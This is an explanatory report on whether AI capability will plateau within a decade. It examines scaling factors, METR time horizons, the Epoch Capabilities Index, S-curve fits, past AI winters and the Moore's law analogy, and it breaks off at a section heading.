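# Will AI capability reach a plateau within ten years?

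## What would count as a plateau?

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the capability of the best AI systems barely rises. Capability has climbed steeply since about 2019, mostly through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some people expect the climb to stop before about 2036, while others expect it to continue or speed up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, treats a stall, a slowdown, steady progress and an acceleration as all plausible by 2030, and finds little agreement about which is most likely.

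Some of the disagreement is about what "plateau" means. People use the word when companies buy fewer chips, when a new model disappoints, and when the technology stops improving. A forecast that companies will buy fewer chips can come true while the technology shows no sign of stalling.

### The claim, link by link

The expectation of a plateau usually rests on a story about how AI moves forward. It has five links:

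1. AI improves by jumps. A new method opens up and models get much better in a short time.
2. Each jump brings productivity gains to the people and firms that use the models.
3. Each jump then meets a wall, an obstacle that sharply cuts the return on that particular way of improving AI.
4. Within about ten years one of these walls will hold, and for years no new method will get past it.
5. It will hold below superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

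Progress can plateau for lack of money as well as for physical reasons, as it did in aviation. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it. The last topped out at around 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

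The first three links are reasons to believe the conclusion, which is stated in links 4 and 5. Refuting link 1 would not rule out a plateau, because progress could be smooth and still stop. Link 1 is also open to doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from Google DeepMind, attributes gains in the efficiency of AI methods mostly to many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design that today's language models use.

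Link 2 matters because companies pay for the next jump, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they may cut investment sharply if spending on this scale fails to bring in revenue. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relays a current version of this worry from Stanford's long-running study of AI, which is that scaling is hitting limits and AI "is not yet paying its way".

AI could keep becoming more capable, though, even if its usefulness levelled off. *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a column in News India Times, argues that AI's power is "unlikely to keep climbing", because people apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, and what remains is work like curing cancer, where experiments on living systems take years. That may be right, but it is an argument about what AI can get done rather than how intelligent it can become.

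Link 4 needs a duration. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence and fear it, but in *But won't we run out of data*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they grant that AI techniques might hit a wall and give humanity "a respite of some sort" first. A respite of several years would count as a plateau, since the claim does not require a permanent ceiling.

Link 5 depends on the level of capability one has in mind. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set AGI lower, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A system better than any single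 scientist but weaker than a whole research field would not count as ASI by this definition. A higher threshold leaves more room for a plateau below it, so a forecast is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold it uses.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Developers first pre-train these models to predict very large amounts of text and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful answers or actions. RL suits mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

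Inference scaling lets a trained model compute for longer on each task. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said it was a sugar cube. A second model wrote out its reasoning first, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly chose coffee beans. The three scaling methods can reach separate limits, so a claim that "scaling has hit a wall" is incomplete unless it specifies which method.

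All of them consume compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations, and researchers call this algorithmic progress. Training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods gives effective compute. For the growth of effective compute Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors:

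1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year and stress that each factor is uncertain.

### Slower inputs, slower progress, no progress

If investment stayed at its present level, its growth factor would fall from 2.5 to 1, but effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year if the other two factors stayed the same. They might fall too, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. But effective compute would stop growing only if the product of all three factors fell to 1.

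Slower growth in inputs does not necessarily lead to a plateau. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scores higher on a range of tests, including a set of doctoral-level science questions. Other inputs may have grown in the meantime, since experiments and other research account for most of AI companies' compute spending. A plateau is also possible while inputs grow, because each additional unit of compute may improve capability less than the last.

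Growth in capability can slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, reports that one popular measure of AI progress was rising about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Even at threefold a year, the length of tasks that AI systems can manage would grow from one hour to 27 hours in three years.

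The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in scenarios that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, distinguishes progress that slows from progress that stalls. Only stalled progress is a plateau. The "progress slows" scenario resembles antibiotic discovery, which continued after its golden era but produced fewer new antibiotics. The "progress stalls" scenario resembles the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

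Even that would not stop the use of AI from changing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Firms could keep finding productivity gains from models that had stopped improving.

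### Two yardsticks

Judging whether capability has stopped rising requires a way to measure it. Much of the debate centers on a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers, working at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated times for the rest. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

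For each model they fitted this formula:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

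METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are something like new hires. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Horizons also differ by domain. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

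Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real work is messier than the test tasks and that models handle far shorter stretches of it. He also finds the gap widening, so his objection applies to the slope of the horizon as well as its level.

The second yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Single tests age quickly. An old one cannot separate two strong models that both score near 100%, and a hard one cannot separate two weak models that both score zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching tests together through the models that had sat several of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted

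score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α a slope for each test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Only differences between C and D matter, so the researchers had to pin the scale down somewhere, and they set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to zero. The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A stall in one kind of work might therefore not show up in the average.

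Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January revision of the suite, and within weeks was describing even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". It treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Once a model solves nearly every task, later models can score only slightly higher, so the trend line flattens even if capability keeps rising.

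In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It is quite possible, then, that AI will keep improving on tasks a program can grade while lagging on other tasks. A plateau in the sense of link 4 would have to cover both kinds of task.

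### Why the start of an S-curve looks like an exponential

Talk of plateaus nearly always comes with an S-shaped curve. The standard one is the logistic:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The logistic curve is C = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where C is capability at time t, K is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t0 is the midpoint. At t = t0 the exponent is zero, so C = K/2. Capability grows at the rate kC(1 − C/K). As capability rises, the factor C increases and the factor (1 − C/K) shrinks, and growth is fastest at C = K/2.

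That midpoint is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. When executives speak of an "AI inflection point," they mean nearly the reverse, the moment when sales or the technology take off.

Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately C ≈ K·e^(k(t − t0)), a plain exponential. The true curve falls short of this exponential by the fraction C/K, which is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. METR puts the error on a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, as large as the shortfall at the inflection point. But errors tend to shift all models in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single measurement.

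Early data cannot determine the ceiling either. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint t0 later by one doubling time leaves the early curve the same. If capability doubles every seven months, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by only about six years. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because small differences in the data yield very different ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's data and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed, whereas Kwa and colleagues had reported one far in the future.

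A date like that is at least easy to test, because a logistic curve less than doubles after its midpoint. If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. If it less than doubled in that time, on tests hard enough to measure further improvement, that would count as a plateau.

Whether growth is slowing can depend on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that one unit of their capability score corresponds to a roughly fortyfold longer time horizon, so a straight line on their scale means exponential growth in the time horizon. If growth stops, the line is flat on both scales. Claims that growth is not exponential therefore need careful reading. Ge and colleagues gave a later version of their paper the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the original they conclude that the increase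 is "plateauing or possibly linear", and linear growth has no ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also come closest to describing the whole chain mathematically. They model overall capability as the product of several S-curves, one per technology, with staggered midpoints. The version they fit to data has two curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that RL adds. The product grows exponentially while all the curves are in their early stages. The growth rate drops as each technology matures, and the product flattens after the last midpoint. A further breakthrough would add another curve and raise the ceiling.

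The model shows how a series of separate jumps can look like one smooth exponential. It cannot show that the jumps will end, because Ge and colleagues fixed the number of technologies in advance. They acknowledge that a plateau without new breakthroughs is "baked into" the model, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

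## Have earlier walls stopped AI progress?

Since 1970, people have declared several times that AI had hit a wall. Two of those episodes, in the 1970s and 1980s, led to years of reduced funding and prestige for the field. Three others came between 2022 and 2025, and stronger models appeared within about a year after each. Funding, a particular method and capability can each stall without the others, so it matters which of them stopped and for how long.

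### The Lighthill report, 1973

In 1972 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving a growing number of grant applications. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) combined his survey with comments from other scientists. Lighthill found that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the impact researchers had promised.

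He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps, and each added step multiplies the number of sequences. With ten options at each step, six steps give a million sequences and nine steps give a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further, so better hardware alone could not get past this wall.

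The editors who archived the report by Lighthill and colleagues write that British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came out of a meeting in September 1982. Historians disagree about whether AI also declined elsewhere. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates a first "AI winter", a period of scarce funding and low interest, from the mid-1970s to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it never happened. He describes steady growth through the decade, citing a rise in membership of the main American computing society's AI group from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

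Lighthill's verdicts on particular tasks show better how long the technical walls lasted. He thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach". According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, Bell Labs technology for recognising handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. He also considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". By 1984 IBM had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, and by the end of the 1990s home computers could take usable dictation. Both walls fell roughly 25 years after his verdicts. The successful methods learned from large amounts of data, whereas earlier researchers had tried to write the knowledge in by hand.

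### The expert-systems bust

In the 1980s companies took up expert systems. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge down as rules, which a program chained together to reach a conclusion. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the best-known example, XCON, which turned customers' requirements into computer configurations and began with 480 rules. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

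At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which every startup failed, government programmes collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Communications of the ACM reports that events closely matched his description. DARPA, the American military's research agency, abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. By 1989, Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining software that was supposed to reduce the need for experts. Expert systems also gave unreliable answers near the limits of what their rules covered and could not learn, and Senator notes that they often covered only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of what doctors do.

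Estimates of how long this winter lasted depend on the measure. Senator ends it in the mid-1990s. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Yet capability in narrow tasks did not plateau in those years. Dictation and digit recognition improved greatly, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Hopes for general intelligence faded, however. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more".

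Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were held back for much longer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removed that limit, but researchers then needed a way to adjust all the weights. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated one in 1986, 17 years later. Even then, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, partly because the method needed vast amounts of data and computing power.

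### Three alarms since 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger networks produced fluent text without becoming trustworthy, that returns to scale might already be diminishing, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols used in older systems. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a clear advance on its predecessors, so the essay was soon wrong as a warning of an imminent stall. Marcus's complaint about reliability has lasted longer, and Senator still lists hallucination, the confident production of false statements, among the problems researchers debate.

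The alarm of November 2024 came from inside the industry. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* cites a Reuters report in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and longtime advocate of scaling, said that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Everyone is looking for the next thing," he added. Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company with far less money than its rivals, so he stood to benefit if scale mattered less.

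The Information had also reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One OpenAI employee said Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good training data, and said that training on AI-generated text made new models resemble old ones.

OpenAI had already released one way round the wall, a preview of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports. Reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with inference scaling, which means letting a model think for longer. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* explains why the gains can compound. A model that thinks for longer reaches more correct answers, so the next round of training has more correct answers to reward. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that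 letting a poker program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. The journalist behind Obsolete had predicted a disappointing next generation, but changed his mind in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*. He cited the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software. It had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. A 2026 OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so the true gain was probably smaller.

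The reports may still have been right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and GPT-5 later outscored it, probably with less training compute. CFG compares the situation to the car industry around 2010, when improvements to combustion engines were slowing just as the first hybrids and electric cars came onto the market. The comparison suggests that AI could keep improving even if pre-training has hit a wall.

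The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted the next round of concern about a plateau. Many users found the model underwhelming, and enough of them missed the older GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Senator observes that people became more sceptical of reaching AGI through scale after the release.

Part of the disappointment came from the release schedule, because the same total gain looks less impressive when companies spread it over more releases. Almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but o3 followed its predecessor by about three and a half months, as *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* notes. By August 2025, users were comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months old.

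From late 2025 developers released models that worked much better as agents, which write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours. By early 2026 such models had nearly saturated METR's enlarged task suite. Naam's objection that messy real work lags behind such tests applies here too, but nothing in those results looks like a stall. The agent models extended the reinforcement learning behind o1 to longer tasks and more tools rather than using a wholly new method, so the recoveries of 2024 and 2025 are partly the same event.

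### How stacked S-curves keep rising

People who expect progress to continue often explain this record with stacked S-curves, in which each method levels off but a new one takes over before progress has stalled for long. The personal blog rob137 compares AI developers to a driver who is low on fuel and keeps finding petrol stations in the mist. The driver cannot plan for them, but so far they have appeared often enough.

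To see what the argument depends on, suppose the capability of each method follows the logistic curve given earlier, with a growth rate k of 2 a year. Three methods have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, with midpoints in years 2, 5 and 8. People always use the best method available, so overall capability follows the envelope of the three curves, which is the highest value among them at any time.

| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Best of three | Best without method 3 |
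|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 88.1 | 18.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 98.2 | 119.2 | 119.2 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 99.8 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 880.8 | 880.8 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 982.0 | 982.0 | 100.0 |

With all three methods, capability grows tenfold every three years, from 5 in year 2 to 50 in year 5 and 500 in year 8, even though each method levels off on its own. At that rate, capability doubles about every eleven months. Without method 3, capability plateaus, rising by less than 2% between years 7 and 10.

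The last two columns are identical up to year 6, so an observer could not tell from any amount of data on the best systems which future was coming. The successor might be visible by then, but with a score of 18 against 88 it would look like a poor alternative, as neural networks did for decades. Over a limited period, a late successor can have the same effect as one that never arrives. If method 3 arrived three years late, the flat stretch would last about three years, and if it arrived ten years late, about ten.

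As in Ge and colleagues' model, the result depends on an assumption made in advance, here the arrival times.

### What the record can support

The recent cases are some evidence against a plateau. Forecasts of a general stall made in 2022, 2024 and 2025 soon proved wrong, and progress resumed by more than one route. The search for successor methods also has far more funding now than during the expert-systems boom. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Senator cites, which is a different order of magnitude from investment in that boom even after inflation.

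Three cases are very few, though, as a rough calculation with Laplace's rule of succession shows. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of the chance of success. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance that the next case succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a success means getting past a wall within about a year, the three recent alarms give an 80% chance of passing the next wall. The chance of passing the next three in a row is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7, or 57%. Counting the two winters as failures lowers these figures to 57% and 24%. The rule also treats the walls as independent trials with the same chance of success, which overstates the evidence for future success when two of the past successes rest on the same method.

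The AI winters are stronger evidence for a plateau, because a plateau need only last several years. Someone who predicted in 1987 that AI would recover was right, but might have waited a decade or more to see it. The walls that held for decades were limits of particular methods, and the field progressed by abandoning those methods. Expert systems never led to general intelligence, and Communications of the ACM reports that Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, has reached 30 million rules without fulfilling its founder's vision.

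Recent successors have also had unusually favourable conditions. According to Genewein and colleagues' figures, the computing power developers can buy grows 3.75-fold a year, or about 53-fold in three years. Neural networks had a workable training method in 1986, but enough data and computing power took decades to arrive. If data and computing power grow more slowly from now on, the next good idea could be delayed in the same way, and gaps that have lasted months could last years.

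Concentration on one approach may also slow the search for its successor. Senator counted the papers at a leading AI conference whose titles mentioned large language models and found one in 2022, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. According to Communications of the ACM, AI research became more varied during the second AI winter because researchers had lost faith in the dominant approaches, which made room for new ones. A larger field will not necessarily find a successor sooner if most researchers work on the current method. But reasoning models came out of mainstream research, so the next successor could too.

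### The comparison with Moore's law

Marcus warned in a 2022 essay that the regularities behind AI scaling might fail one day, as Moore's law arguably had. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades it was more valuable because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling. Smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose more than 700-fold, from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004.

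Dennard scaling broke down around 2005, when tiny transistors began to leak too much current. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 ran at about 6 gigahertz, less than twice as fast as those of 20 years earlier. But transistor counts kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors for multiple processor cores and later for specialised chips, including the graphics processors that train today's AI.

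These substitutes did only part of the old job. A faster clock speeds up every program, while extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. Amdahl's law gives the gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a program can divide 90% of its work among cores, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster than one core, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Training a neural network consists mostly of arithmetic that divides well, so AI gained a great deal from additional cores. Programs that have to proceed one step at a time gained much less.

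Something similar could happen to AI capability. If pre-training has stopped delivering large gains, reinforcement learning may still greatly improve AI's mathematics and coding, while work that a program cannot check improves slowly. Average scores could keep rising for years.

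## Is measured capability already levelling off?

Neither of the two main measures of AI capability had levelled off by November 2026. METR's time horizon was doubling about twice as fast as it had on average from 2019 to 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising at a steady rate. Critics dispute how well these measures reflect AI's ability to do real work, and the tests behind them are running out of tasks hard enough for the best models.

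### The trends up to November 2026

METR's 50% horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this horizon from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR put a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) described the alarm that followed on social media. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

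| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled every three and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal cites for the whole recent trend. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or just under three months. The later doubling time is slightly longer, but METR changed its tasks and corrected its modelling between the two estimates, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, the pace that *METR Time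 Horizons* predicted would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These gains may be narrower than they look. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which draw mostly on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be confident of that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone also fit a one-time jump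 at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He rejects that reading because of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR included those models when it estimated that the company was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### An S-curve through METR's data

The most direct argument that growth has begun to level off comes from Ge and colleagues, who published their paper in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

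log h = β0 + β1 · d

Here h is the horizon and d the model's release date. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in log h, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same horizons:

h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

The parameter γ is the ceiling, δ1 sets how quickly the curve rises, and δ1 and δ2 together determine the midpoint. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. On that fit, the number of minutes the horizon gained each month would have been falling for five months when GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out.

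The two fits disagree partly because they use different scales. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised them in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, and misses GPT-5's horizon, which was 137 minutes on METR's original task suite (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), by 10%. In minutes, the squared errors are 16 for GPT-4 and about 188 for GPT-5, so the GPT-5 miss counts about twelve times as much, despite being much smaller in relative terms. In logarithms, the GPT-4 miss counts about 50 times as much.

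An S-curve fitted to time horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, depends almost entirely on the last few models. Logarithms suit the data better because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to compare the errors of curves fitted in such different ways.

Their paper does not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated by doubling the curve's value at its midpoint, since an S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling there. tdo gives original-suite horizons of 92 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. A straight line between them passes through 103 minutes on 6 June, the curve's midpoint. The fitted curve should be close to that, since its average squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes. The ceiling is therefore about 206 minutes,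 or nearly three and a half hours.

Models soon passed the implied ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the data, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, 40% above that ceiling. The measurement was very uncertain, with a confidence interval extending past 20 hours.

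The later measurements are harder to dismiss, although they come from METR's newer suites. The first revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives four and a half to five hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at about that level, but its central estimate is more than twice as high, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is at least eight times as high. An S-curve fitted to the newer data could still have a ceiling, but the ceiling would be much higher and the midpoint later.

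### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' model of base ability and reasoning gives a reason to expect levelling off. In it, the horizon is:

h = γ1 · h_base · (1 + γ2 · h_reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models that developers did not train to reason. Base ability and reasoning ability both depend on the release date, and the researchers tried three curve shapes for each. S-curves had the lowest average squared error, at 204, compared with 512 for flexible curves made of polynomial pieces and 2,875 for exponentials. With S-curves, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The S-curve fit implies that gains from pre-training were already slowing when reasoning became the main source of progress, and that gains from reasoning would soon slow too.

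Comparing the errors gives little evidence about which shape is right, so it supports S-curves less than it appears to. METR's plain exponential has an error of 340, compared with 2,875 for the two-part exponential. But the two-part exponential can reproduce the plain one almost exactly if γ2 is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. It does worse because the researchers chose its parameters to predict success on individual tasks rather than to match the horizons.

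A better test is to compare the forecasts with later models. The two-part model gives about the same horizons as METR's exponential until roughly 3 July 2026 and then flattens. An exponential that doubles every seven months from GPT-5's original value reaches nearly seven hours by that date, or nine to ten hours after adjustment for the newer suite. METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours by then, so growth was faster than both forecasts predicted.

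The theory behind the model runs into a similar difficulty. In a simplified version with k equal technologies, whose midpoints are α units of time apart, Ge and colleagues show that capability between the first and last midpoints is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of f, the slope of its logarithm, is k − x/α. It falls steadily as time x passes, so doubling times should lengthen. The doubling time METR measures has instead shortened, from about seven months to under four. A new technology that improves faster than the old ones could explain this, and agents that work for hours with many tools might count as one. But if every unexpected gain counts as a new technology, the model no longer predicts when progress will slow.

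### Why the ceiling is hard to find

Data near the midpoint of an S-curve are only slightly more useful than early data for estimating its ceiling. The table shows three S-curves that pass exactly through METR's original time-horizon estimates for o3 and GPT-5 but have ceilings that differ tenfold.

| Ceiling | Horizon on 19 November 2025 | Horizon on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | 2 h 49 min | 3 h 24 min |
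| 6.9 hours | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 42 min |
| 34 hours | 3 h 16 min | about 10 h |

The first date is the day GPT-5.1 Codex Max was released, when Ge and colleagues' data end. The highest curve is then only 16% above the lowest, a gap much smaller than METR's error on a single model, which is about a factor of two. A year later the highest curve is almost three times the lowest. The ceiling therefore becomes visible only after one of the curves has slowed a great deal.

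This also counts against confident forecasts of continued growth. If GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours were the midpoint of an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 hours, the data up to November 2026 would look much the same. The steep trend rules out a plateau that has already begun, but it is little evidence of whether one will begin in 2028.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

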